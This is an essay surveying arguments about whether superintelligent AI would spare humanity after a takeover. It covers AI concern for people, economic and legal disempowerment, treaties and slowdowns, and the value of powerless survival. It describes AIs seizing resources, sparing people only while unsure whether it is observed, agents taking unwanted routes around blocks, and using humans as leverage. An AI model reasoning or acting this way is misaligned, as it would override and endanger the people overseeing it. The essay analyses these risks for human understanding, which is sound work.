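In the first case, sparing us becomes harder to justify as the AI learns how much it could own, because W rises while v stays the same. In the second, the AI's wealth makes no difference. Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments depend on something like the second kind of caring. Greenblatt points out that people often behave this way, and that hardly anybody would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics think this is because people have trouble grasping large numbers, which a superintelligence would not.

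### Caring about something else

An AI might also care about something that only resembles people. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that evolution could have filled in many details of human kindness differently, and that a very different mind would probably develop something people would not recognise as kindness. He compares an AI's concern for humans with human concern for nature. People trying to preserve the wilderness might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and might end up with a pleasant imitation of the wilderness. An AI could similarly replace people with an improved version. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's estimates imagined crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work all day.

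Greenblatt defends a more ordinary kindness. He thinks that if people came across aliens who wanted only to go on living on their own planet, people would respect that wish. One of his critics proposed a harder case, a species whose morality demands that everyone, including the children, be turned into paperclips. Many people would step in to save the children, and the aliens would see this as a terrible wrong. Both examples are plausible. Respect for what others want exists, but it weakens when the stronger party finds those wants appalling, and nobody knows what an AI would think of ours.

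A superintelligence that spared us might face other claimants too. A reply to Yudkowsky's essay imagines people begging GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's language models, to spare the Earth. It answers that GPT-99 would then want a planet too, as would GPT-98 and all the rest, and that the hominids who invented fire had a better claim than the people who built the first chatbots. If each claimant received as much sunlight as the Earth does, 2.2 billion of them would use up the Sun's entire output. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would likewise have to give up more resources.

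An AI could avoid most of these claims by giving special weight to beings that already exist. A commenter on Soares's essay described one such motive, a respect for the boundaries of any being that can be wronged. An AI with this motive would leave existing people alone, but it would not create humans if there were none and would owe nothing to extinct species. This seems a more promising basis for human survival than affection, because the AI would not need to like people or understand what is good for them.

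The cryptographer Wei Dai thought the whole debate had left out the worst possibility. An indifferent AI kills people and is finished with them. An AI that cares about people in the wrong way has a reason to keep them alive, perhaps in conditions worse than death and with no means of escape. Dai complained that Christiano and Shulman talked of AIs keeping people alive without mentioning this danger in the same breath, or mentioned it so vaguely that readers would miss it. Greenblatt's notes do mention one way it could happen, if one AI threatened to hurt people in order to put pressure on another. Slight concern therefore makes extinction less likely but adds a risk that indifference does not carry. (A comfortable life as an AI's pet is a milder possibility, and people disagree about whether it would be bad at all.)

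### Sparing people to impress others

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them out of caution. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a superintelligence cannot be sure it is alone in the universe, and might need millions of years to find out. If it later met others as powerful as itself, they would want to know how it had treated those who had helped it, just as potential business partners would be wary of a billionaire who had killed his own mother for $77. Keeping people alive would take few of its resources and could help it show that it was trustworthy if such a meeting ever happened.

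Christiano mentions a related reason for an AI to be cautious. A civilisation that had kept control of its AI might run simulations in which other AIs believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat their makers well. An AI that had just taken over could not easily rule out being in such a simulation.

The sums look favourable at first. Let p be the chance that some powerful agent will reward the AI for sparing people, q the chance that one will reward it equally for doing something else with them, B the reward as a share of the AI's resources, and c the cost of sparing people. Caution favours people if:

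(p − q) × B > c

If sparing people uses a billionth of the AI's resources and the reward is 1 per cent of them, p needs to exceed q by only one in ten million. But the same reasoning applies to rewards for not sparing people, and nobody knows which kind of reward is more likely. Aliens might offer more for a perfectly preserved sample of humanity in storage than for a living society that had changed over millions of years. Stored brain scans would also take fewer resources to keep, and the AI could sell them to a wider range of buyers.

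The signal may not mean much. Other readers replied that a superintelligence would see people as something like rocks, unable to bargain or retaliate, so its treatment of them would tell other superintelligences little about how it treats equals. The first reader answered that any agent that might one day be the weaker party would still take note. That is reasonable, but such an agent would need trustworthy evidence of what had happened on Earth, and the AI would control all the records. Caution also protects people only while the AI is unsure whether anyone is watching, because it would have no use for a good reputation if it became confident that nobody was.

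### What today's models show

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are much more persistent than o1 was. They work on long tasks, recover from their own mistakes and try another approach when the first is blocked, sometimes one that nobody wanted them to take. The break-in at Hugging Face is a serious example. Their persistence confirms Yudkowsky's prediction that training on harder problems would produce more tenacious systems, but it does not show that any of them has an unbounded goal.

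The same companies' models also speak considerately to people, usually refuse to help with serious harm, and can explain human values as well as most humans. In 2023, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why such behaviour was not evidence against Soares's argument. Many older arguments that an AI would misunderstand human values date from before language models could discuss those values.

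Soares replied that he had always expected AI to understand what people value, and that the difficulty was to make it care. A model that can predict what a kind person would say need not be kind, just as an actor need not share a character's feelings. If an AI did care about anything, he expected it to care about a mixture of things that accompany human welfare in ordinary life but would stop doing so when a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. The commenter answered that companies not only teach models to predict text but also train them to prefer some responses to others, and that a model that already understands kindness should learn to be kind more easily than one that doesn't.

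Kind behaviour in conversation is some evidence for the commenter's view, and nobody had that much evidence when Soares and Yudkowsky first formed theirs. But developers select for kind behaviour, so a model that cared about people would look much the same as one that had learnt to sound caring. The models are also considerate in some kinds of work and relentless in others, and it is unclear which tendency would prevail if the two conflicted and nobody could correct the result.

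Yudkowsky has remarked that nobody has ever offered unambitious people the universe, so we can learn little from their modest lives about what they would do with it. The same applies to existing AI models, none of which has had the power to choose between human lives and the resources of a solar system. Later systems may be trained by different methods, partly devised by other AIs, and could change a good deal before they have that choice.

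## Whether law and property would hold

Suppose that no AI wishes people harm and none has seized power. Many AIs, companies and governments trade and compete under something like today's law, and machines do nearly all the work. People could still lose their place if machines outbid them for land and energy, or if governments stopped needing them. Those who expect people to do well usually base that expectation on people owning property.

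### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson thinks good law would protect people better than giving machines the right values would. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he imagines somebody who has to leave home and choose another country. She would want neighbours who traded with her and did not rob her. She would not look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or study surveys of what the locals believe. Hanson would choose robots in the same way. Once they are vastly more capable than people, the choice becomes like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer and live on what they own, so they mainly need the locals to respect property.

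Hanson thinks this could last if the machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. The machines would need contracts and courts to deal with each other, and these could also protect humans. Humans would then be able to live comfortably on their savings in a very rich universe, though they would not be central to it.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs might respect the law even when they could easily rob people, because if AIs seized what humans own, every AI would have to worry that it might be next. Owners who feared this would stop working and investing, leaving less for even the thieves to buy. He gives the example of Alaska, where the other 49 states could change the law and take about $1 trillion in private and state property, but don't. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have another reason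 to want a law that protects owners who are no longer useful.

This works only if AIs own something. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that today's law probably traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although both would lose heavily in the conflict. They propose giving AIs some of the rights corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. Their list does not include the right to vote, which matters because software can copy itself. A reader of *Superintelligence 17*, a study guide to a chapter by Nick Bostrom, noted that most people want everyone to vote, nearly everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to buy elections. A society could hardly keep all three rules if a rich AI could pay for a million copies of itself.

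Assadi's argument is weak because a thief can choose a victim whose loss frightens nobody else. Robbing Alaskans would alarm Ohioans because the two groups are so alike, but a rule that took property only from biological owners might not alarm machines. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty. Congress took the hills in 1877, after prospectors found gold there, and other Americans went on trusting their own title deeds. In 1980 the Supreme Court recognised the Lakota's claim and upheld compensation of more than $100 million, but it did not return the land.

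### Work that nobody would miss

Most people own little and live on wages, so they need to know what their work would be worth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, answers with a mathematical model. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He makes three main assumptions:

- With enough computing power, machines can do every kind of work, including physical and social work.
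- The supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.
- Markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computers earn what they add to output.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work does not, and his possible examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

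Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output from each unit of computing. A worker earns the value of the computing she saves. If replacing her would take computing that could produce $30 an hour elsewhere, her wage stays at $30 an hour however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of all income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

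Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them, at which point labour would earn half of all income. Ten more doublings would cut labour's share to 0.1 per cent.

Total wages would still be at least as high as before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a small cross-section of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they produce things in the old way and earn the old wages. A competitive economy already maximises output, so moving them cannot raise it, and they must therefore already earn at least that much outside the zone. The guarantee covers workers as a group, so someone with a rare skill could still suffer a sudden pay cut when a machine became able to do the same work.

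The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the machine economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, combined wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This second reply depends on people keeping their property, since higher rents help only those who still own something to rent out.

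Mechanize's *Life after work*, published by a company with a commercial interest in automation, makes the same assumption. It predicts low wages but vastly greater human wealth from investments, rents and government payments. People without investments would depend on the government payments. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone.

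His title refers to a loss that money would not make up for. If half of all workers stopped work today, the economy would collapse. In his model, output would hardly fall, so workers could no longer threaten anyone with a general strike.

### A smaller share of a larger world

People could keep getting richer while owning a shrinking share of the world. Suppose humans and machines start with 100 units of wealth each. Human wealth grows at 5 per cent a year, a good return by present standards, while machine wealth doubles every year, about as fast as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could grow.

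| Years | Human holding | Machine economy | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 128 | 3,200 | 3.8 per cent |
| 10 | 163 | 102,400 | 0.16 per cent |
| 20 | 265 | 105 million | 0.00025 per cent |
| 30 | 432 | 107 billion | 0.0000004 per cent |

After about 33 years, the human share of all wealth is as small as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, but people are five times as rich as they were at the start. If they can still buy food, houses and medicine, the shrinking share does them no material harm.

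It becomes dangerous when machines bid for something that people must have and nobody can make more of. The Earth's land is the clearest case. If people spend a fraction h of their wealth H on land, and machines spend a fraction m of their wealth M, the share of the land that people can afford is:

hH / (hH + mM)

If people spend half their wealth on land and machines spend only a thousandth of theirs, people can afford 44 per cent of the land after ten years, about 10 per cent after thirteen and 3 per cent after fifteen. If machines spent a millionth instead, people's share would fall to 10 per cent only about eleven years later. To be safe, people would need the fraction that machines spend on the Earth's land to shrink as fast as the machines' wealth grew. That could happen if nearly all the machines' expansion took place in space.

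People who already own land do not have to buy it, and rising prices make them rich on paper. But a government might tax land at its market value. A family with an income of $100,000 and land worth $200,000 could easily pay a 1 per cent tax of $2,000. If the price of land doubled every year while the family's income grew at 5 per cent, the tax would exceed the income in the seventh year. The family and its neighbours could sell at a high price, but if enough people did so, humanity would have nowhere on Earth to live, despite the money from the sales.

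People could try to keep pace with the machines by investing in them, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites his example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' capital was farmland, while the new fortunes came from factories and railways. A modern investor can spread her money more widely, but an index fund buys companies that are already established. A new company that grows fast on its own profits may never need to sell her a share. Even if it does sell her one, its managers will know far more about the business than she does, and if they are superhuman machines, she could hardly check what they tell her.

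Even small losses add up. If the human share of the economy shrinks by a fraction ℓ each time the economy doubles, then after n doublings people keep:

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ

Over the 44 doublings to a full Dyson swarm, losing 1 per cent each time would leave people with 64 per cent of what they started with, and losing 10 per cent would leave them with 1 per cent. People also have to live on their investments. If they consumed half their returns and so doubled their wealth every 20 months, while machines reinvested everything and doubled theirs every 12, then in ten years the human holding would shrink to a sixteenth of its initial size relative to the machines'.

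The decline of the aristocracy is good evidence that an owning class can lose control of an economy peacefully, but it does little to show that the losers die, since many landed families stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks prosperous. Moving from relative to absolute disempowerment takes more than dilution, such as a government that no longer protects people's remaining wealth.

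### Governments that need nobody

Property lasts only as long as somebody enforces it, and for humans that has meant the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work, which gives people influence even when nobody listens to them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

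American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If people lost their wages and machines bought more, firms would increasingly produce for machines. Some goods that people need might then become expensive or disappear, while entertainment and other intellectual products that machines can make cheaply stayed plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline could begin early, since few people will train for years to do a job they expect a machine to take.

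Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler who treats the people too badly risks a revolt, or an army that refuses to fire on the crowd. Taxes on the profits machines make could replace taxes on people, and machines could guard the palace and detect protests before they formed. Some oil-funded governments already show what can happen when rulers do not need taxpayers. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that "Full automation could make every state a petrostate". He adds that a small country with automated factories could outgun a much larger one without them, so even a government that cared about its citizens would feel pressure to automate its army.

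Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, but it had democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Pensioners are another. Governments support millions of people who will never work again, though pensioners vote and have children who work. Both cases suggest that good institutions can outlast some, but not necessarily all, of the conditions that produced them.

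Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AIs could keep such an idea in circulation and improve it. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the writing became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but a commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* fears a more serious version, in which a culture run largely by AIs persuades people to give up control, so that they consent to losing their property.

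These changes can make one another worse. If automation takes away people's wages, the state can tax the machines and send everyone a cheque. The payments replace lost income but weaken people politically, because they now rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument explains why governments would lose a reason to serve people, but it does not establish how many would stop, or how soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a tenth of the essential work, those people would keep a good deal of bargaining power.

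### Kindness that wears away

Some writers on AI risk think that people would probably die out within decades even after a smooth and fairly kind takeoff. They grant that the first superhuman AIs are as decent as good people, that defence is easier than attack, and that an agreement protects the Earth. But they expect this kindness to erode through the process Hutter described, in which the machines that seek more resources outgrow the rest. Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he saw a 40 per cent chance that people would hand over control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction, with the last of them dying between 2040 and 2050.

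The strength of this pressure depends on what share of their resources the machines must give up to be kind. Suppose two groups of machines start equal. One reinvests everything and doubles every year. The other gives 1 per cent of its yearly output to keep people alive, so it grows 1.99-fold each year. After 44 years, the second group still has about 45 per cent of the total. If it gave 10 per cent, it would have less than 10 per cent of the total. If it gave a billionth, the difference would be too small to measure. Competition would therefore remove kindness mainly in the early years, when sparing the Earth takes a large share of the machines' resources.

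AIs could also lose their concern for people by accident. If 1 per cent of the AIs that still cared about people stopped caring each time they redesigned themselves, and none started again, fewer than 1 per cent would still care after 500 redesigns. At one redesign a week, that would take less than ten years.

Software can protect its goals in a way animals can't, by copying them exactly and checking the copy. AIs that wanted their successors to care about people could agree to test every new model and stop anyone who built one that didn't. They would have to agree while the AIs that cared were still strong enough to enforce it. This would create a police force more powerful than any rival. One of Hanson's readers objected that laws shared with robots must also prevent such a concentration of power, and it is hard to see how one set of institutions could both enforce the agreement and prevent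 that concentration.

Fast minds also have more opportunities to start a war. Econlib (2016) raised this against Hanson's picture of a world economy run by uploads, who might live through years of their own time in one of our days. A small risk of conflict in each of their generations becomes a large risk in each of ours. If the risk were one in a thousand per generation, and a generation passed in a week, the chance of at least one conflict in thirty human years would be:

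1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶⁵ ≈ 79 per cent

This treats the risk as constant. A long peace might reduce it by giving people time to build trust and institutions. According to Econlib, the risk would instead rise, because the uploads would soon develop their own identity and have little to do with humans.

### Reserving the Earth

People could try to agree to ban land sales to machines, keep industry on Earth below the waste-heat limit, and open the rest of the solar system to the machines. The ban would prevent families from selling their land to machines one by one. Early on, most machines might accept the agreement, since they could grow faster by claiming empty asteroids than by fighting over farmland.

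At one doubling a year, the machines would fill the empty space around the Sun and enclose it within decades. Growth would then have to slow, because the next nearest star is more than four light-years away and the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time. Once they had filled a sphere 100 light-years in radius, doubling its volume would take at least another 26 years. The Earth would then be a tiny part of what they owned, but also one of the last untouched supplies of rock near the Sun.

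Nature reserves show that a powerful group can leave valuable land alone for a long time. Countries have kept miners out of Antarctica under a treaty of 1959 and a mining ban agreed in 1991, but mining there would be very expensive, so they have given up little. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco dam a valley in Yosemite for water, although Yosemite was already a national park. A reserve is safe while those who could take it prefer not to, and its inhabitants usually have no say. The other popular comparison, with horses, is even less useful for judging an agreement of this kind, because horses never owned land or signed agreements.

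Rules for space could give people a share of what is produced there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it does not clearly settle who owns the material that a company digs up. Governments could settle this by charging a fee on energy and materials from space and paying it equally to everyone, as a right that nobody could sell. If the fee were 1 per cent of output, then after output had doubled 20 times it would bring in about 10,000 times the whole economy's initial output. People would together keep their 1 per cent share without having to guess which companies would succeed.

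The fee would be hard to collect. Moravec's robot companies obeyed human tax law on Earth, but their descendants in space gradually stopped. The fee would be safest if the machines had an interest in keeping the system going, which is why Assadi would let them own property. Kulveit and colleagues consider instead restricting how much AIs may own, because they fear dilution more than theft. An AI has less reason to defend property if it owns none, but less need of human customers and voters if it owns a great deal. As a compromise, a permanent fee would let AIs own most of the new wealth while people kept a fixed part of it.

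### Slowing down

Slower growth would give people more time to set up such protections. If the machine economy in the earlier example doubled every ten years instead of every year, people would still hold 35 per cent of all wealth after 30 years.

Calls for restraint grew in 2026, including some from the industry. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI wanted common safety limits, and Common Dreams reported urgent calls to halt the race. Binder doubts that a halt could last. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, he argues, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, because a two-year lead means four times the production when output doubles every year. If both stopped, they would still have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. Binder argues that the temptation would never fade and that "someone would say yes."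 Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar problem: if only some countries protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

This is a strong objection to a pause by one company or country, but a weaker one to an agreement with inspectors and penalties. A defector that started with a thousandth of the world's industry would need ten doublings to catch up, even if everybody else stood still. Mines, factories and power stations are hard to hide for that long, and the others could act while the defector was still small. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, so inspectors would have a better chance of controlling an industrial explosion than an intelligence explosion.

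An agreement would also have to last. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. That might be enough for a slowdown, which has to last only until people find a more durable way to protect themselves. An agreement protecting a reserve on Earth would need much better odds, because it would have to hold for as long as anyone wanted to live there.

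## Whether survival without power is enough

Suppose such an agreement holds. Machines own the rest of the solar system, and people live well on a green Earth but cannot change what the machines do next. This is the third outcome on the scale. People who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether human civilisation has survived.

### Four things that could survive

They often have different things in mind when they talk of preserving humanity. At least four could survive, and some can survive without the others:

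- Lives: the people alive now, and the children they have, go on living and live well.
- Ways of life: languages, religions, families, crafts and festivals continue among people who care about them.
- Self-government: people make the decisions that shape their common future, and can reverse them.
- A larger future: people or their descendants may still become far more numerous, longer-lived or more capable than they are today.

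A conquered nation can keep its language and religion for centuries without governing itself, whereas an emigrant family may lose its language within two generations even if it prospers.

Ways of life are the easiest of the four to overlook. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Nick Bostrom's work on human extinction for overlooking them. It argues that genocide threatens the whole species even when some of the victims survive, because its perpetrators want to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. Machines that kept everybody healthy but let only one culture continue would do the same kind of damage without killing anyone.

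### Lost potential

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the best-known reason to call a comfortable but powerless future a catastrophe. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. One kind is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches nearly the highest possible level of technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and can never correct this.

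By Bostrom's figures, that part could be very small. If a billion people live on the Earth for the billion years or so that it stays habitable, there will be about 10¹⁶ human lives of a century each. He estimates that biological humans could live a total of at least 10³⁴ years across the reachable universe, or about 10³² such lives. Keeping only the Earth would save about one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible. If the value of lives simply adds up, this is hardly better than extinction.

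The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in support, reasoned on a smaller scale. He argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will be habitable for at least another billion. If machines left people in peace for that billion years, humanity would keep nearly all the time Parfit feared losing. So the same style of argument can imply that sparing the Earth preserves nearly all of humanity's expected future or almost none of it, depending on whether that future included settling the galaxies.

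Bostrom also defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, not as our species, because he sees no reason to think a biological category captures what matters. Machines that people build would seem to qualify. If they spread through the galaxies and lived good lives, they might fulfil the potential in his definition even if people had no part in it. If they were not conscious, the galaxies would be just as rich, but nobody would be there to experience it. The definition alone therefore cannot settle whether it would be a catastrophe for people to be left powerless, since that depends on whether the machines are conscious and what their lives are like.

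Bostrom also makes an argument that does not depend on counting lives. People may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they have reason to keep the ability to learn better and change course. If humanity cannot control its future, it has lost that ability, however pleasant its circumstances. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any deep change in human nature may be an existential catastrophe. A reserve that kept people exactly as they are might be such a catastrophe even if everyone in it was happy.

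In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted a harm as terminal if it killed its victims or left them with far less chance of the sort of life they aspire to, and gave life imprisonment as an example. By that standard, confinement to a garden Earth would be a terminal harm only to people who aspire to a life among the stars.

### Nesov's baseline

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, thinks the present course of AI development probably leads to this outcome. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he expects people to survive and live well on a tiny share of the universe but never to get more.

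He starts from how people treat animals. Species die out when preserving them takes a lot of resources or is hard to organise, and farm animals suffer because people extract something from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would not make them suffer by exploiting them, and preserving them would take few of its resources. Once it had set aside some matter and energy for people, it could make their world about as good as those resources allowed. But giving them more would mean giving up something it wanted for itself.

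The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AIs must care about people at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Nesov compares this to how people probably would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and posed no risk. Second, the AIs must pass this concern on to their successors. Third, people must survive the transition, when AIs do not yet have an overwhelming advantage.

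Nesov suggests that the first human-level AIs might make slight concern for people more likely to last. A superintelligence with different goals would endanger them too, so they might hold back its development, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to build it safely. One commenter thought this very unlikely and expected any capable AI to press ahead. They also called survival without power fragile, because AIs that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share power. But the range in between looks wide, since sparing the Earth might take less than a ten-thousandth of a mature civilisation's resources, while an equal partnership would take half.

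In the comments, Nesov gives humanity a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the universe, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a future badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment. These are guesses, and they depend heavily on the assumption of slight concern.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The two definitions give very different losses if Nesov is right and the machines then take the universe. People lose all of it as potential, but only 2 per cent of it in expected value, because they were never likely to get it.

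Even a tiny share could be vast by present standards. Nesov counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach. If people received just one star like the Sun, each of today's eight billion would have about 2,400 times as much power as all of humanity now uses. But they would lack room to grow. A given amount of matter can support only so much thinking, so none of them could become the equal of the minds in charge. In the very distant future, when resources run short everywhere, people with a small holding would have to accept shorter lives or a smaller population.

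Nesov thinks humanity should wait before building AI that could rival it. The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that a delay of a thousand years would lose only about one part in 5.5 million of it. If the wait raised humanity's chance of getting a large share of the universe from 2 to 3 per cent, the gain would far exceed the loss. But people alive today would probably be dead by then, and some want AI soon because it might greatly extend their lives. Nesov doubts that many of them are serious, because so few people arrange to be frozen after death in the hope of revival. This is weak evidence, since somebody can want a longer life and doubt that freezing works, as one of his commenters does. Better forecasts would not remove the choice between present lives and a larger future.

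### Lives that never steered history

Most people who have ever lived had no noticeable influence on history. Medieval peasants did not choose their kings, but many must have had lives worth living. Yudkowsky grants in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that many people were no doubt happy in peasant huts with barely enough to eat. If that was enough for them, a healthy and prosperous population ruled by machines might seem to have little to complain about. According to one commenter, however, Yudkowsky does not find it acceptable for humanity to survive with only a tiny share of the universe.

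Every life might be good in a world where humanity is permanently powerless, and something could still have gone wrong for the species. A peasant had no say in the affairs of the kingdom, but other people did, and his descendants could win the vote. In a permanently powerless humanity, nobody would have a say, and their descendants could not gain one.

People might also find that nothing was left worth doing. Bostrom considers this possibility in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, where he imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. People there lose more than their jobs. Exercise loses some of its point if a pill keeps you fit, and so does bringing up children if a robot would do it better. Bostrom suggests that a good deal could remain, including pleasure, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they adopt to have something to strive for, as players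 do in a game. Some purposes might even be natural, since a tradition may need people to carry it on and a friend may want a present you made yourself.

People would face much the same loss of purpose if they kept their power, since obedient superintelligences would also do everything better than humans could. This is therefore a worry about nearly any successful singularity, and only a small part of the case against disempowerment. The exception is government, because people in power would still have at least one serious job, deciding what the machines were for.

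### Machines as heirs

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec is willing to give up more than power. He treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will learn from us and eventually seek their own fortunes while their parents fade away. Parents do not usually think it a disaster if their children outlive and outdo them.

Nesov would accept machines as part of humanity's future only if people would endorse them after careful reflection. He could therefore agree with Moravec on all the facts about galaxies full of thriving machines and still see them as a loss, though Moravec saw them as an inheritance.

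*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the EA Forum, challenges the assumption that avoiding human disempowerment is the same as securing a good future. It argues that AIs could be moral agents, and that people could entrust the future to them even if those AIs did not serve human interests.

The comparison with children has limits. Children inherit their parents' biology and grow up among people, while an AI whose training gave it strange goals might have little in common with its makers. Children also take over from a generation that was going to die anyway, whereas humanity could have continued if machines had not replaced it.

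### The happy pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea of being the family pet.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls survival without power slavery, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On that theory, somebody dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without regard to your interests or opinions, even if they never do. Even a benevolent dictator therefore dominates his subjects, because their freedom depends on his permission.

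Sparrow argues that citizens can live under a powerful government and still be free if the government must justify its decisions to them and they can overthrow it when it fails to. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us would dominate us, because it could harm us if it did want to. People who knew this would have a strong reason to please it, and would find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react.

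Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could remove him from power, yet many people want there to be a perfectly good God. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could would step in. Luck thinks the future where the AI steps in is clearly better, and concludes that we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop us for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children.

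This shows that domination is not always the worst outcome. But the AI in the example is wise and good by assumption, and Luck is not confident that a real one would be. Parental power also ends when the children grow up, whereas the disempowerment Nesov expects is permanent.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had a similar argument in plainer terms. One thought human values did not rule out life as a pet, since most people grew up in the care of powerful parents and many adults today do not live by their own strength. "It's better to be a happy pet than to be dead," this reader wrote. Another answered that human choices would no longer affect the course of civilisation, though individuals might have great freedom in their personal lives. A third thought people would lose control of their personal lives as well.

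Much of this disagreement comes from comparing life as a pet with different alternatives. Being a happy pet is better than being dead, but Sparrow compares the pet with a free person who never built the machine, and concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Somebody could consistently oppose building a superintelligence and still accept its care if one arrived anyway. The reader who defended pets allowed that banning superintelligence before it arrived might be right, if the ban gave people time to develop AIs that cared about them more.

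### Some possible worlds

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the protector god scenario, an almost all-powerful AI makes people happy while preserving their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the descendants scenario, AIs replace people but give them a graceful exit, so people come to see the AIs as worthy heirs.

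| Outcome | Lives | Ways of life | Self-government | A larger future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | Only the feeling of it | As far as the AI allows |
| Zookeeper | Some, unhappy | Hardly | No | Not for people |
| Descendants | Until the last person dies | Only as the machines' heritage | No | Yes, if machines count as heirs |
| Life as an upload | Disputed | Partly, in a simulated world | Depends on who controls the computers | Yes, if uploads can get more computing power |

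Life under the protector god would feel like freedom, and someone who cares only about people having good lives would have no objection to it. But Sparrow would consider it a dictatorship that nobody could challenge, because nobody could find the dictator.

Nesov suggests that machines in a hurry might scan everyone, then rebuild them or run them as uploads later, when it was more convenient. Machines willing to use fewer resources on humans might let everyone die and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans to form its first society. Nesov says that this would preserve the future of humanity even though it would kill the people now living.

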